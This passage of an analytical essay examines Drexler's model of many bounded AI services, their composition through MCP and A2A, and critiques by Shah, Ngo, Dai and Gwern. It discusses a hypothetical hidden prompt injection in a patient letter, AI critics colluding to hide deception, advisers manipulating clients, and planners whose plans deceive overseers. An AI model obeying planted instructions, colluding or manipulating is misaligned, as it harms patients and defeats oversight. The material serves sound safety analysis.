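# Governing many bounded AI services: how they combine, how to watch them and who answers for them

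## What a bounded AI service is and what it means to govern many of them

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a limited result for a given task, using limited resources in limited time. A machine translation service, for example, takes text in one language, returns it in another, and then stops. Developers now often connect several narrow services to do work that would otherwise require one general system. Governing such a group means setting rules for how the services connect, monitoring what they do together, and deciding which people and firms are responsible when the group causes harm.

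The idea entered AI safety largely through Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report proposed that highly capable AI could take the form of many services instead of a single machine with its own goals, a model it called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). The forum LessWrong summarizes Drexler's use of "service" as "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". The opposite of such a service is an agentic AGI, an artificial general intelligence that can do any task people routinely do and pursues open-ended goals for as long as it runs.

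A service that translates a letter can be limited in task, resources and time. Its task is that one letter, its resources might be the letter's text, a medical dictionary and a few seconds of computing, and its time ends when it returns the translation. Its knowledge can still be broad. Drexler thought that a translator would improve with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and he argued that a narrow task does not require narrow knowledge. A very knowledgeable system can therefore count as a service purely because of what people ask it to do and what they connect it to.

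### Services and agents

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, though the term has other uses. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports no consensus on a definition and instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates workflows, where programmers set the steps in code, from agents, where a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) directs its own steps. Anthropic found that some of its customers use "agent" for both.

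Software can be both an agent and a service. For example, software that books one medical appointment might read a calendar, text the patient an offer, wait for an answer and try another slot. It is an agent because it chooses its own steps, and a service because it stops once the appointment is booked. Drexler likewise treats agents as one class of service. An agent is no longer a service when its goal has no end point, such as "keep the clinic full", and the same software could be given either goal.

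Even this test gives unclear answers. The booking job lasts as long as the patient takes to reply. Software that keeps its memory between jobs carries information from one patient to the next. A service that answers a million requests a year is limited in each one, but its deployment has no end date. Anthropic notes that developers commonly add stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of steps. These impose a time limit where the task does not supply one. It seems better to treat "bounded" as a matter of degree and to ask which limits hold for a given system and what enforces them.

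### A referral letter and four firms

In an invented case, a hospital receives a referral letter in Portuguese about a patient with chest pain. Four services, each from a different firm, turn the letter into an appointment.

| Service | What its firm receives | What it returns | What its firm does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The letter in Portuguese | The letter in English | The symptom list, the score, the appointment |
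| Symptom extraction | The letter in English | A coded list of symptoms | The original letter, the score, the appointment |
| Urgency scoring | The coded list and the patient's age | A score from 1 to 5 | The letter in either language, the appointment |
| Booking | The score, the patient's contact details, the clinic's calendar | A confirmed appointment | The letter, the symptoms |

Suppose the letter describes chest pain that does not ease with rest, and the translation drops the "not". Chest pain that persists at rest is a warning sign, while pain that eases with rest is usually less urgent. The extraction service lists what the English text contains, the scoring service scores that list correctly, and the booking service finds a slot in six weeks. Only the translation was wrong, and the translation firm never learns about the six-week wait. IMDA describes the same mechanism in supply chains,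 where one invented stock figure can lead to a series of bad orders downstream.

A second failure can occur without anyone making a mistake. The letter records that the pain began two days ago. The extraction firm's contract covers symptoms but not their dates, and the scoring firm's model treats a symptom without a date as long-standing. Both services meet their specifications, but the patient still waits six weeks because the specifications are incompatible.

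Only the hospital holds both the letter and the appointment, but it bought the services so that its staff would not have to read every letter and check every booking. The hospital also cannot tell from its own records whether two of the four services run on the same underlying model, whether the scoring firm replaced its model last week, or whether the extraction firm sends difficult passages to a fifth company.

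### Three forms of composition

Composition means connecting services so that one's output becomes another's input. The hospital could do this in three ways, which differ in who decides the route a letter takes.

In a fixed chain, programmers set the order of the steps beforehand, so every letter goes through translation, extraction, scoring and then booking. Anthropic calls this prompt chaining when each step is a call to a language model, and its guide suggests adding checks in ordinary code between the steps. The hospital could, for example, halt the chain whenever a drug dose in the Portuguese text has no match in the English. A fixed chain is the easiest form to test because somebody can draw the whole route and run sample letters through it. It is also rigid, so a letter with a laboratory report attached gets the same four steps as any other.

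An orchestrator is a system that splits a task, assigns the pieces to services and assembles the results. In Anthropic's description, a central language model works out the pieces from the input, so nobody lists them in advance. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a financial report. Agent A has agent B search for market news and company filings, agent C extract the revenue and income figures, and agent D run code to analyse the trends in those figures. Agent A then writes the summary. At the hospital, an orchestrator could skip translation for a letter in English and call an extra service for the laboratory report. The route would then vary from letter to letter, but one system would still hold a record of it.

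In open exchange, services find one another and pass work along without a central coordinator. The extraction service finds a Brazilian drug name that it cannot code, looks up a terminology service in a public directory and sends it the passage. The hospital never chose the firm that runs the terminology service and may never hear of it. Tomašev and colleagues think a very capable network could form this way in the future, through direct contact between agents, shared directories and the purchase of skills, but they are not describing present networks. A milder version, which IMDA calls a swarm, exists inside single organisations, where several agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other as needed. Real systems can mix these forms. For example, a firm that runs its own orchestrator may handle the second step of a fixed chain at the hospital.

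### What the connection protocols do

Any of these forms takes a lot of work if programmers must write new code for every pair of systems. Two open standards are meant to make this unnecessary.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the design document for the July 2026 version, defines three roles. The host is the application that contains or calls the language model. A server is a program that offers something useful, such as a database search. A client is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. The project's introductory page compares MCP to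 a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same shape of plug.

Its design principles address who sees what. Servers should receive only the context they need, the full conversation history stays with the host, and no server should be able to "see into" another. If the hospital runs the host and the four firms run servers, the arrangement is close to the one in the table above. Each firm receives part of the exchange, and the hospital keeps all of it. The host controls what is sent out, so it determines how much each firm receives.

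Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets an agent hand a task to another agent, possibly one that belongs to a stranger. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an agent publishes an "agent card", a file in a set format that lists its skills and address. Any other agent can look up the card and delegate a task based on it, without a human arranging the handover. Ghumare's guide for programmers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), explains that the card sits at a fixed address on the agent's website or in a registry. The requesting agent sends a message and, unless the reply is quick, gets back a task with an identifier. It can then follow the task through a short list of states (submitted, working, waiting for input, completed, failed and a few more) and collect the result.

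A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so the requesting side does not see its tools, memory, model or plan. A hospital that delegated the extraction step over A2A would get the symptom list and learn that the task was complete, but it would not learn from the protocol that a terminology firm had read part of the letter. This opacity makes commercial sense, since few firms want to show customers how their product works, but it means A2A makes open exchange easier without making it much more visible.

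The A2A documentation recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents because tools behave more predictably than agents. It also says that an agent with a well-defined skill could offer that skill through MCP, as if it were a tool, so the protocols don't clearly separate services from agents either. Neither protocol checks whether the content of a message is correct, so a translation that is missing a "not" is still a valid message in both.

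### Bounds on ability and bounds on permission

When people call a service limited, they can mean that either its ability or its permission is bounded. A bound on ability limits what a system can do, whatever access it has. A bound on permission limits the data, tools and actions it can reach, however capable it is.

An older translation model, trained only on pairs of sentences in two languages, has a bound on ability. It could do nothing with the password to the clinic's calendar, because it can only turn sentences into other sentences. Drexler expected training to push services towards this kind of bound, because a developer who optimises a translation system for both quality and efficiency will get one that uses its computing only for translation.

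Many services in 2026 are instead built by giving a general language model a narrow role through written instructions. IMDA lists such instructions among the core components of an agent. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network may all be copies of one base model, and that much of their specialisation then comes from the scaffolding, which is the code and prompts around the model. The translator and the booking agent at the hospital could be the same model with different instructions. Specialised models are still in use, and Tomašev and colleagues expect demand for them to last because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks. But when a service is a general model in a narrow role, its only bound is what it is permitted to do.

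An instruction is a poor substitute for a technical limit. IMDA warns that guardrails written into a prompt can be bypassed or "forgotten", and advises firms to enforce human approval through system-level controls where they can. The translator can't book an appointment without a login for the calendar, whatever a letter says. If it has a login and is only told not to use it, the hospital is relying on the model to follow that instruction.

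Permissions can be narrow or broad. IMDA distinguishes tools that work only in a sealed test environment from tools that reach a firm's internal systems or the outside world, and read access from write access. Dividing work among several agents helps keep permissions narrow, because each agent needs only some of the permissions that a single agent would need. At the broad extreme, computer-use agents work mainly through a computer with a browser and can do anything there that a person could. Limits set by permissions are also easy to lose. If a service is built on a general model, an administrator can change what it can do by adding one tool, without retraining, but adding the tool would not have this effect if the model's own abilities were limited.

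Combining services can also weaken the protection that permissions provide. Suppose somebody hides a line in the Portuguese letter telling any AI system that reads it to mark the case as most urgent. The translator has no access to the calendar, but it passes the line along in English, and the extraction and scoring services act on it. The booking service, which has permission to write to the calendar, then gives the patient tomorrow's first slot. The hidden line has changed the calendar even though every service stayed within its permissions.

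### Three questions about a chain of services

A combination of services can behave in ways that its parts do not. Testing the four hospital services one at a time would not reveal the fault with the missing date, and IMDA warns more generally that agents together can behave in ways nobody can predict by testing each one individually. It adds that researchers are still studying how far systems of many agents bring risks of a different kind. Combinations can also gain abilities. In the financial example from Tomašev and colleagues, none of the four agents could produce the report alone.

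With a fixed chain of services, the hospital can log every handover if it makes the effort. With open exchange, it can see only what passes between itself and the firms it deals with directly. IMDA lists limited visibility into third-party agents as a separate risk factor. A regulator who wanted to know how many hospitals depend on the same scoring model would have to ask every hospital, and some might not know.

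It can also be unclear who answers for the result. Tomašev and colleagues refer to a "problem of many hands", the difficulty of tracing an outcome to anyone when many have contributed to it. IMDA says that humans must remain accountable and that organisations should clearly define how they and their vendors divide responsibility. This is hard at the hospital because each of the four firms has a contract with the hospital but none has a contract with the others, and there may be no clause in any of the four contracts about the date on which a pain began.

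## Drexler's argument that bounded services can be combined safely

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* in response to a scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had examined in *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers build a machine that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities, and the machine then pursues its own goals. Drexler agreed that AI could become that capable, perhaps quickly, but he didn't think it had to take this form. He released the text as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018, and his examples are mostly translation, vision and game-playing systems from those years. The examples illustrate his argument but don't test it, so his case for combining services safely is theoretical.

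In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, written for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) reduced the argument to a few questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development itself consists of tasks, so AI can automate it. Better AI then helps to build still better AI, which eventually leads to services for every task people want done. Drexler called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", meaning that he expected AI to develop roughly this way and also recommended that developers keep to it. If firms build open-ended agents anyway, the forecast fails, but the recommendation might still be good. In the blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reader who had discussed the model with him several times called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions.

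### Covering the space of tasks

Human organisations do things that none of their members could do alone. A chemical company needs people who know organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These people can train separately and at the same time because their subjects depend little on one another, and merging their daily jobs would bring little benefit. Drexler expected AI systems to specialise for the same reasons. As evidence, he cited a 2017 translation model from Google, in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of thousands. The networks all had the same design at first, but during training they came to specialise in different points of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning these roles. This suggests that specialisation is efficient. However, Google trained the parts together as one model, so the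 example doesn't show that services from separate firms will work together as well.

To explain how specialised services could add up to general ability, Drexler imagines a map on which every point is a task and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the map, like a tile. A service that translates Portuguese medical letters is a small tile, and a general translator is a larger one that includes it. If the tiles cover the whole map, the services together can do every task, even though no single service can do them all.

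Something must then match each task to the right service. Drexler suggests embeddings, which are lists of numbers (often hundreds of them) that represent an item so that similar items get similar lists. If *q* is the list for a task and *k* is the list for a service, a common measure of how close they are is the cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

A score near 1 means a close match. Two random lists this long almost always score near 0, so a clearly higher score is unlikely to be chance. The lists could encode the type of task, its subject, the output the user wants, and constraints such as speed. This kind of search works at scale. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million lists within milliseconds on one processor, and Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. He adds that the map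 would still be a useful way to think about services even if another matching method proved better.

A poor product recommendation does little harm, though, and a close match doesn't guarantee that a service is suitable. The hospital's scoring service would be in exactly the right place on the map, even though it treats undated symptoms as long-standing.

When no existing service covers a task, Drexler proposes using a second layer of services that build new ones. Some would train a new model for a task that resembles earlier ones, which takes longer and costs more the first time. They would be backed by broader, slower services that carry out AI research. This second layer makes Drexler's model of AI services "comprehensive". Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities, so a collection of services that can always add another service counts as generally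 intelligent.

### Building services as a set of bounded tasks

Drexler wanted to avoid a single machine that can do everything, and he argues that AI services can build any other system without one. He says that AI research consists of many smaller jobs, such as proposing a network design, choosing a training method, assembling data, running benchmarks and collecting complaints from users, and that none of these requires such a machine. By 2017 researchers had automated some of the search for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the software searched through. As AI takes over more of these jobs, each round of tools helps build the next, and no system has to rewrite itself. This process does not need agents, although it may produce them.

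Drexler treats cancer research the same way. An earlier paper on AI alignment had warned that a superintelligent machine given the task of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler divides the work into developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biology, reviewing competing proposals and allocating money, with physicians and regulators overseeing the parts that affect patients. The people who run the programme, rather than any single system, then hold the goal of curing cancer, and they decide what to fund next.

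Drexler also separates building a service from using it. A translation service does not need the machinery that trains translation services. Its developers can gather data from every copy in use, train a new version centrally and test it before release, while the copies in use stay fixed. With *N* copies, collecting a given amount of experience takes 1/*N* of the time, and the training cost per copy also falls to 1/*N*. If developers correct each new error promptly after one copy meets it, the chance that any particular copy is the one that meets it is at most 1/*N*. His main example is self-driving cars that pool their experience.

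Drexler thought human control need not slow automated research. People would cause delays if they took part in every step, but they can instead set objectives, judge results and watch for trouble from outside the loop. He thought basic research needed little human intervention because a better training algorithm does not affect the world until somebody uses it. That reasoning holds only if the automated researchers themselves cannot affect anything outside the laboratory.

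Drexler's last point is that developers would have little incentive to build a self-improving general agent. Anyone who could build one would first have tools good enough to build the services customers pay for, so the agent would add little practical value. The argument depends on specialised services being about as good and as cheap as a general agent, which is a claim about markets as much as about technology.

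### Optimisation as a constraint

Drexler argues that powerful optimisation can make an AI system safer when its task is bounded, because it can remove abilities the task doesn't need. A car optimised for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation system will not be able to plan a driving route, because route planning takes up computing capacity and does nothing for the translation. Writers on AI risk often treat powerful optimisation as a danger in itself, since a machine that searches harder for ways to meet a goal may find ways that nobody wanted.

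Drexler gives no formula, but a developer's objective under his proposal could look like this:

score = quality on the task − *a* × resources used − *b* × unintended effects

An ability that uses resources without raising quality lowers the score, so training tends to remove it, and stronger optimisation removes it more thoroughly. A developer could set the weight *a* above the market price of computing to train out planning and modelling that the task does not require. Drexler writes that the components of AI development systems will have no time to "daydream about world domination" if this kind of pressure is strong enough.

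Drexler extends the idea to a case where developers already have a powerful system that they don't trust. They could go back to earlier saved versions and have a variety of systems compete to write the shortest program that can still learn a range of test tasks, such as translation, chemical synthesis and theorem proving. A program that short would have no room for knowledge of geography or history, or for a plan against its makers. Developers could then train it on whatever each new task required.

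Drexler's argument requires a bounded task, an objective that penalises resource use and side effects, and unwanted abilities that can be separated from useful ones. The last condition is a problem even in his favourite example, translation. An optimiser would not remove a translation system's knowledge of chemistry or psychology, because both improve the translation. Broader tasks leave even fewer abilities to remove.

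Services that are general language models with narrow instructions raise a further problem, because nobody optimises them for their task. Drexler's own arithmetic may even favour them, since a thousand services can split the cost of training one general model. Running a large model is still expensive, so economic pressure could favour either general models or task-specific ones.

### Control at component boundaries

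Engineers often can't tell how a neural network represents what it has learned, but Drexler thinks they can still control the network from outside by deciding what information goes in. If a system never receives a fact, in training or in use, and can't infer it, its outputs won't contain that fact. The system therefore can't pass the fact to other components, whatever code they use to communicate. Engineers can also withhold storage, so that a system starts each task with no record of the last one.

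At the hospital, the booking service receives only an urgency score from 1 to 5, not the letter. The score can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. The booking firm could learn from it that a patient is probably very ill, but could not reconstruct a page of symptoms.

This seems to be Drexler's most secure claim, provided that the hospital controls the inputs. If the booking service is a general language model, it already has a lot of medical knowledge from its training that the hospital never supplied. A service can also weaken the boundary by inferring information it wasn't given. Drexler accepts this but says inference has limits, since no system could work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that included no language. However, a list of someone's medicines can easily reveal a diagnosis.

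Controlling each service separately also doesn't guarantee control over all of them together. If the same company runs the extraction and booking services, it can match symptoms to names even though neither service receives both. And limiting what information a service receives doesn't limit what it does with that information, as with the hidden line in the Portuguese letter. For such cases, Drexler suggests also watching which services a system calls. A food-production system, for example, has no ordinary reason to call a service for synthesising neurotoxins.

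### Testing stable parts before use

A service that keeps learning after release may drift from the version its developers tested. In Drexler's model the released version is fixed software, so developers can test it at length, reuse it elsewhere and replace it only with another version they have tested. They can also test a component on its own. If a component that predicts whether people would approve of a plan is part of an agent with goals, a tester may not be able to tell an honest prediction from one that serves those goals. Testing the predictor separately removes that doubt.

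Drexler combines this with ordinary engineering practices, such as asking for several competing designs and having a red team attack the chosen one. Developers can control what data a component learns from, how large it is, what it retains between tasks and how narrow its training is, without understanding how it works internally.

These tests are informative only if conditions in use resemble those in the test and the behaviour of the parts predicts the behaviour of the whole. The hospital's missing date shows how the second condition can fail even when the software is stable. Drexler calls for testing whole systems as well as components, which would suit a fixed chain of services. Open exchange is much harder to cover, because a directory of 100 services contains 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, before counting the orders in which they could run.

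### Bounded tasks and the pursuit of power

The fear that capable machines will seek power is based largely on an argument that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals can have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, including staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and gaining resources. Drexler cites AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible chess, and which converts every resource it can reach into chess-playing hardware.

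Drexler answers with another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A highly intelligent system could therefore have the goal of translating one sentence and then stopping. Instrumental convergence applies to goals that concern the indefinite future, but the translation would be finished long before a new data centre could help with it. Pursuing power would waste time and computing. Making the system more intelligent doesn't change this, because it doesn't lengthen the task.

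A critic could accept this for each service and still worry that a collection of them would behave like one powerful agent. The worry often draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical function, called a utility function. Drexler points out that even a system that does nothing meets these conditions, and so does one that acts only once, because a single choice can't contradict another. The theorem also doesn't require the utility function to cover the future of the world.

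The theorem also gives no standard way to add up the functions of several agents. A group of consistent agents can compete, or even reach an outcome worse for all of them than some alternative, so the group as a whole need not maximise anything. Treating the group as one agent would also leave out its users' ability to ask one service for a second opinion on another.

Drexler accepts that a whole economy of services would tend to gain resources and improve its technology. Software that breaks gets scrapped, for instance, so the software that remains tends to protect itself from damage. He calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and says that, like the tendencies of an ecosystem, they don't amount to a will. That may be right, but an economy that steadily took resources from people would be a problem whether or not anything in it intended this.

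Much also depends on how developers score a service, and Drexler's treatment of advice is a good illustration. Suppose that a client accepts a piece of advice with probability *p*, that the result is worth *V* if the client accepts and *W* if not. The expected result is

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*

If developers train an adviser to maximise this total, and *V* is larger than *W*, the adviser can raise its score by manipulating the client to increase *p*. If they train it for the same task but to maximise only *V*, the value of the result given that the client follows the advice, persuasion does not raise its score. Drexler admits that competition may still favour the manipulative adviser, since firms that measure success by demand will tend to sell advice that people like.

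### Collusion between services

Users could ask one highly capable system to check another's work. The standard objection is that the checker might also be deceptive and that the two might collude to hide their deception. Drexler therefore assumes that no individual system is trustworthy and asks how to arrange the systems so that joint deception would fail. He lists five conditions that help collusion and five that disrupt it, then describes design choices that would create the disruptive conditions.

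| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Several systems propose answers to each question |
| Effect of a defector | The deception survives if some systems refuse to join | The deception fails unless every system joins | Several critics examine each answer, and any one of them can expose it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Proposers compete, and critics have the job of finding faults |
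| Repetition | Repeated decisions that every system can observe | Single decisions, most of them unobservable | Fixed copies without memory treat each problem as new |
| Shared knowledge | All the systems know that these conditions hold, and know that the others know | The systems lack much of this knowledge | Each system receives only the information for its own problem |

Repetition matters because partners who meet again can return favours and punish betrayals. A fixed program with no memory can't do either, and it can't negotiate. Shared knowledge matters because a deceptive proposer needs a reason to expect the critics to cooperate. Deception is risky if the proposer has no information about who will examine its answer or what they are looking for. Drexler thinks developers would adopt most of these designs anyway, since competing proposals and independent criticism also improve answers.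 He argues that, in a suitable arrangement, adding more untrustworthy systems makes the whole safer.

A simple calculation shows why Drexler puts so much weight on diversity. Suppose each critic misses half of all deceptive answers. Five critics that fail independently will all miss the same answer about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), but five with identical blind spots will all miss it 50% of the time, which is no better than one critic. Researchers have since measured these correlated errors, meaning mistakes that different systems make on the same cases. Critics that are copies of one base model would also share a history, which Drexler lists among the conditions that help collusion.

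Adding critics also produces more false objections. If each of the five wrongly objects to 10% of good answers, independently of the others, about 41% of good answers will draw at least one objection. Somebody has to read those objections and decide which ones to believe, or a single critic won't be able to stop a deception in practice.

Drexler also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems deduce one another's existence from very little information, reason in the same way and coordinate without exchanging messages. He replies that systems that good at deduction would also realise that very different systems exist, some of them acting as judges, and would conclude that collusion was too risky. This reply works only if the systems really are different. Drexler also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had seen no explicit argument that collusion would be robust.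 This is a fair criticism of the case for robust collusion, but it isn't evidence that collusion is rare.

The argument covers only deliberate deception. The hospital's four services could satisfy all five disruptive conditions and still lose the date the pain began.

### Risks that Drexler accepts

Drexler thought a world of AI services could still be dangerous. He expected ordinary AI risks to arrive sooner than most people thought, and he regarded human choices about how to use AI as a harder problem than any choices AI might make itself. People with harmful aims can use services as easily as anyone else. Services can also disrupt jobs, privacy and military security when nobody intends harm, and they can harm people who enjoy using them. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training rewarded it for supportive emotional relationships and long conversations.

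Drexler gives the example of a system with full internet access and the objective of increasing the money in certain accounts. It could bet that a company's share price will fall, then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. It might buy every skill it needed as a service. Developers could prevent this by keeping training, control and action separate, but Drexler notes that they can also merge these levels, and that having the means of control does not prevent accidents or abuse.

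Services would also make dangerous agents easier to build. A collection that can build any service can build a general agent with open-ended goals, and Drexler thought somebody would probably build one unless others prevented it. He hoped that highly capable security services would be in place by then, after long exercises in which AI systems played attackers and defenders. The defenders would need to have prepared in time and have far more resources than the agent.

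Drexler accepts that connected services might come to act like an agent, in unintended and risky ways, without anyone building one. He points out that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, so developers would have plenty of experience with small failures. He thinks this would make the problem easier than controlling a single machine that rewrites itself. He does not claim to know the conditions under which agent-like behaviour appears, and calls for research on them.

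Finally, Drexler says there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. This makes his model harder to use for regulation, because a law that permitted services and banned agents would need such a line.

### Premises that can be tested

Nobody can yet observe how a collection of superintelligent services would behave, but much of the argument rests on claims that researchers can check with existing systems.

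| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Efficient training for a narrow task removes unrelated abilities | Services trained this way still perform well on unrelated tasks |
| Specialised services can compete with general agents on price and quality | Buyers keep replacing groups of specialised services with one general agent |
| Limits on inputs hold across a chain | Services recover information that the operator withheld from all of them |
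| Tests predict behaviour in use | Connected services often fail in ways that tests of the parts and of the whole both missed |
| Deployed services stay fixed and their tasks end | Many services keep memories between tasks or run towards goals with no end point |
| A bounded task gives a system no reason to seek power | Systems with short, limited tasks acquire access or resources that the tasks do not require |
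| Proposers and critics differ enough to check one another | Critics miss the same deceptive answers far more often than independent critics would |
| Developers can keep connected services from acting like an agent | Groups of services pursue a shared goal that no person set, despite designs meant to prevent it |
| Small failures give warning of large ones | A severe failure occurs with no milder case before it |

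## Objections that AI services will not stay bounded

AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler in 2019 that limited AI services would probably come before any general agent, but they expected a single integrated system to overtake the services later. Wei Dai, who also writes on AI safety, thought that system might follow very soon after the services. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued separately that software that acts will beat software that only advises. They made these arguments in essays, forum posts and comment threads, relying more on reasoning and examples from machine learning than on measurements.

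### One integrated model against many services

Shah based his objection on end-to-end training, in which developers train one network to go from raw input to final output instead of designing separate parts for the steps in between. He observed that this approach had beaten structured systems in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He concluded that, with enough computing power, data and model size, an opaque integrated system would outperform a transparent set of services on any particular task. He limited this claim to the kinds of cases a system has trained on, because he expected structured systems to cope better with unfamiliar ones.

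Drexler replied by email that nobody can train a system end to end on a broad range of work, because such work consists of many tasks with different inputs and outputs. Where linking tasks helps, developers can link services too, for example by jointly training two services that often work together. Shah answered that this would give up much of the safety benefit, because the more closely developers integrate services, the harder it is to tell what information any one of them lacks.

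A commenter suggested testing the disagreement by connecting the inner layers of two networks, such as one that plays Mario and one that translates Greek, to see whether training strengthens the connections. Large language models come close to a rough version of this test, since a single network learns from text on a huge range of subjects. In a July 2023 reassessment of his report, Drexler wrote that these models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services.

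About two years after his first comments, Shah refined his view. He now thought that integrated systems outperform structured ones above some level of data, computing and model size, and that this level is higher for harder tasks. At any given time, structured systems would do the hardest work, and integrated models would gradually take over the easier work. At the hospital, one model might read the Portuguese letter and return an urgency score directly, while connected services ran the rest of the clinic. The hospital would then lose the English text and the symptom list, which it could have checked for errors.

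He thought integrated systems might well specialise in bounded tasks and never search for long-term plans, and he did not claim they would necessarily seek power. He still worried that training could produce a network that runs its own internal search for ways to meet a goal its developers never chose. He also doubted that fixing a released model's software would reveal such a problem in time. A system that can read and plan while in use could study genetics from textbooks until it was confident of a harmful plan, without first trying the plan and failing visibly.

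### Building an agent out of services

Drexler hoped that defenders would have time to build strong security services before anyone built a dangerous agent. Dai asked where this time would come from. He pointed out that Drexler's arguments, if correct, show only that general agents won't arrive before services, not that they will arrive much later. Somebody could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the pair internet access to call other services as needed.

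Shah first replied that a planner combined with an executor would have no reason to seek power. The planner might think for an hour and stop, and the executor would only do the next step, so both would be bounded. Dai answered that a planner asked to cure cancer could run for only an hour and still produce a plan that included deceiving people who might interfere, or even causing human extinction. Shah accepted that the dangerous intermediate goals would be in the plan instead of in the service, but he still thought this was easier to deal with because people can read a plan before anyone carries it out. Dai expected that somebody in a hurry would remove the human review and have the planner write plans for machines to read.

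I find Dai's point stronger now than in 2019, because firms already sell orchestrators with much the same design as his planner and executor.

 Their abilities are still far from what he had in mind, but connecting the parts is no longer the obstacle.

Dai also worried that dangerous services might arrive first, because many services that raise risk only need to solve technical problems, while many that lower it need broad judgement about people and society. Drexler conceded much of this in his 2023 reassessment. He wrote that general agents may be easier to reach than he had thought and that somebody will probably develop them, but he still saw no persuasive argument that they are more valuable or safer than services.

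### Work that does not divide neatly

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo suspected that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a single agent. His example of work that resists division was writing the post itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how separate services would share the job of understanding an idea. The hospital's missing date is a small case of the same problem, since the scoring service never receives the whole letter.

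Ngo accepted that a general system might contain modules, but doubted that people could specify or even understand them without making the system uncompetitive. Each lobe of the human brain does useful computation, but calling the lobes "services" would not make a person bounded. He added that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it may be more efficient to build these into one system that learns new tasks quickly.

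Even if the work can be divided, something has to combine the pieces. Ngo thought that an overseer for arbitrary tasks would need broad knowledge, strong planning and no fixed time limit, because it would have to follow complex plans to the end. An overseer with goals of its own could use every service it controls to pursue them. Shah replied that the overseer could also be built from bounded services, and they agreed that their underlying disagreement was about how well complex work can be divided.

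They also disagreed about how long people would stay in charge. Ngo expected that once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI system's advice, the firm would have no reason to keep the executive, and might give the system a goal like "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Shah thought people would keep making the important decisions for some time, much as drivers follow Google Maps but check that it isn't sending them down a closed road.

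Drexler also quotes and answers a blunter version of the dilemma in a forum comment: dividing a system into services either loses what is essential to intelligence or leaves one service so intelligent that it poses the whole alignment problem by itself. He replies that he never assumed limits on the intelligence of the parts. His case against collusion relies on differences between the systems, so it is meant to hold even if they are very intelligent. This answers the charge that services must be weak, but it doesn't show that people can divide the work.

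### Software that acts and software that advises

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a different proposal, in which AI systems only give information and people approve and carry out every action. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only part of it. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, the process can run at most 1/*h* times as fast, even if everything else becomes instant. A trading firm whose human overseer causes half the delay can therefore at most double its speed, while a competitor that removes the overseer does not face that limit.

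The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also argues that taking actions makes a system more intelligent. A network can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, and which examples to learn from next. AlphaGo, a Go program, first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions not found in the human games. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough training data it should at least match a system that can only advise.

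The economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them. But the argument counts against Drexler less than it may seem, because many of his services, like the booking agent, already act. Many of Gwern's examples also involve choices within computing or training, and letting a network pick its own training examples does not give it access to a bank account. Gwern shows why firms will let AI systems act, but firms could do this without giving any system an open-ended goal.

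### The open agency model

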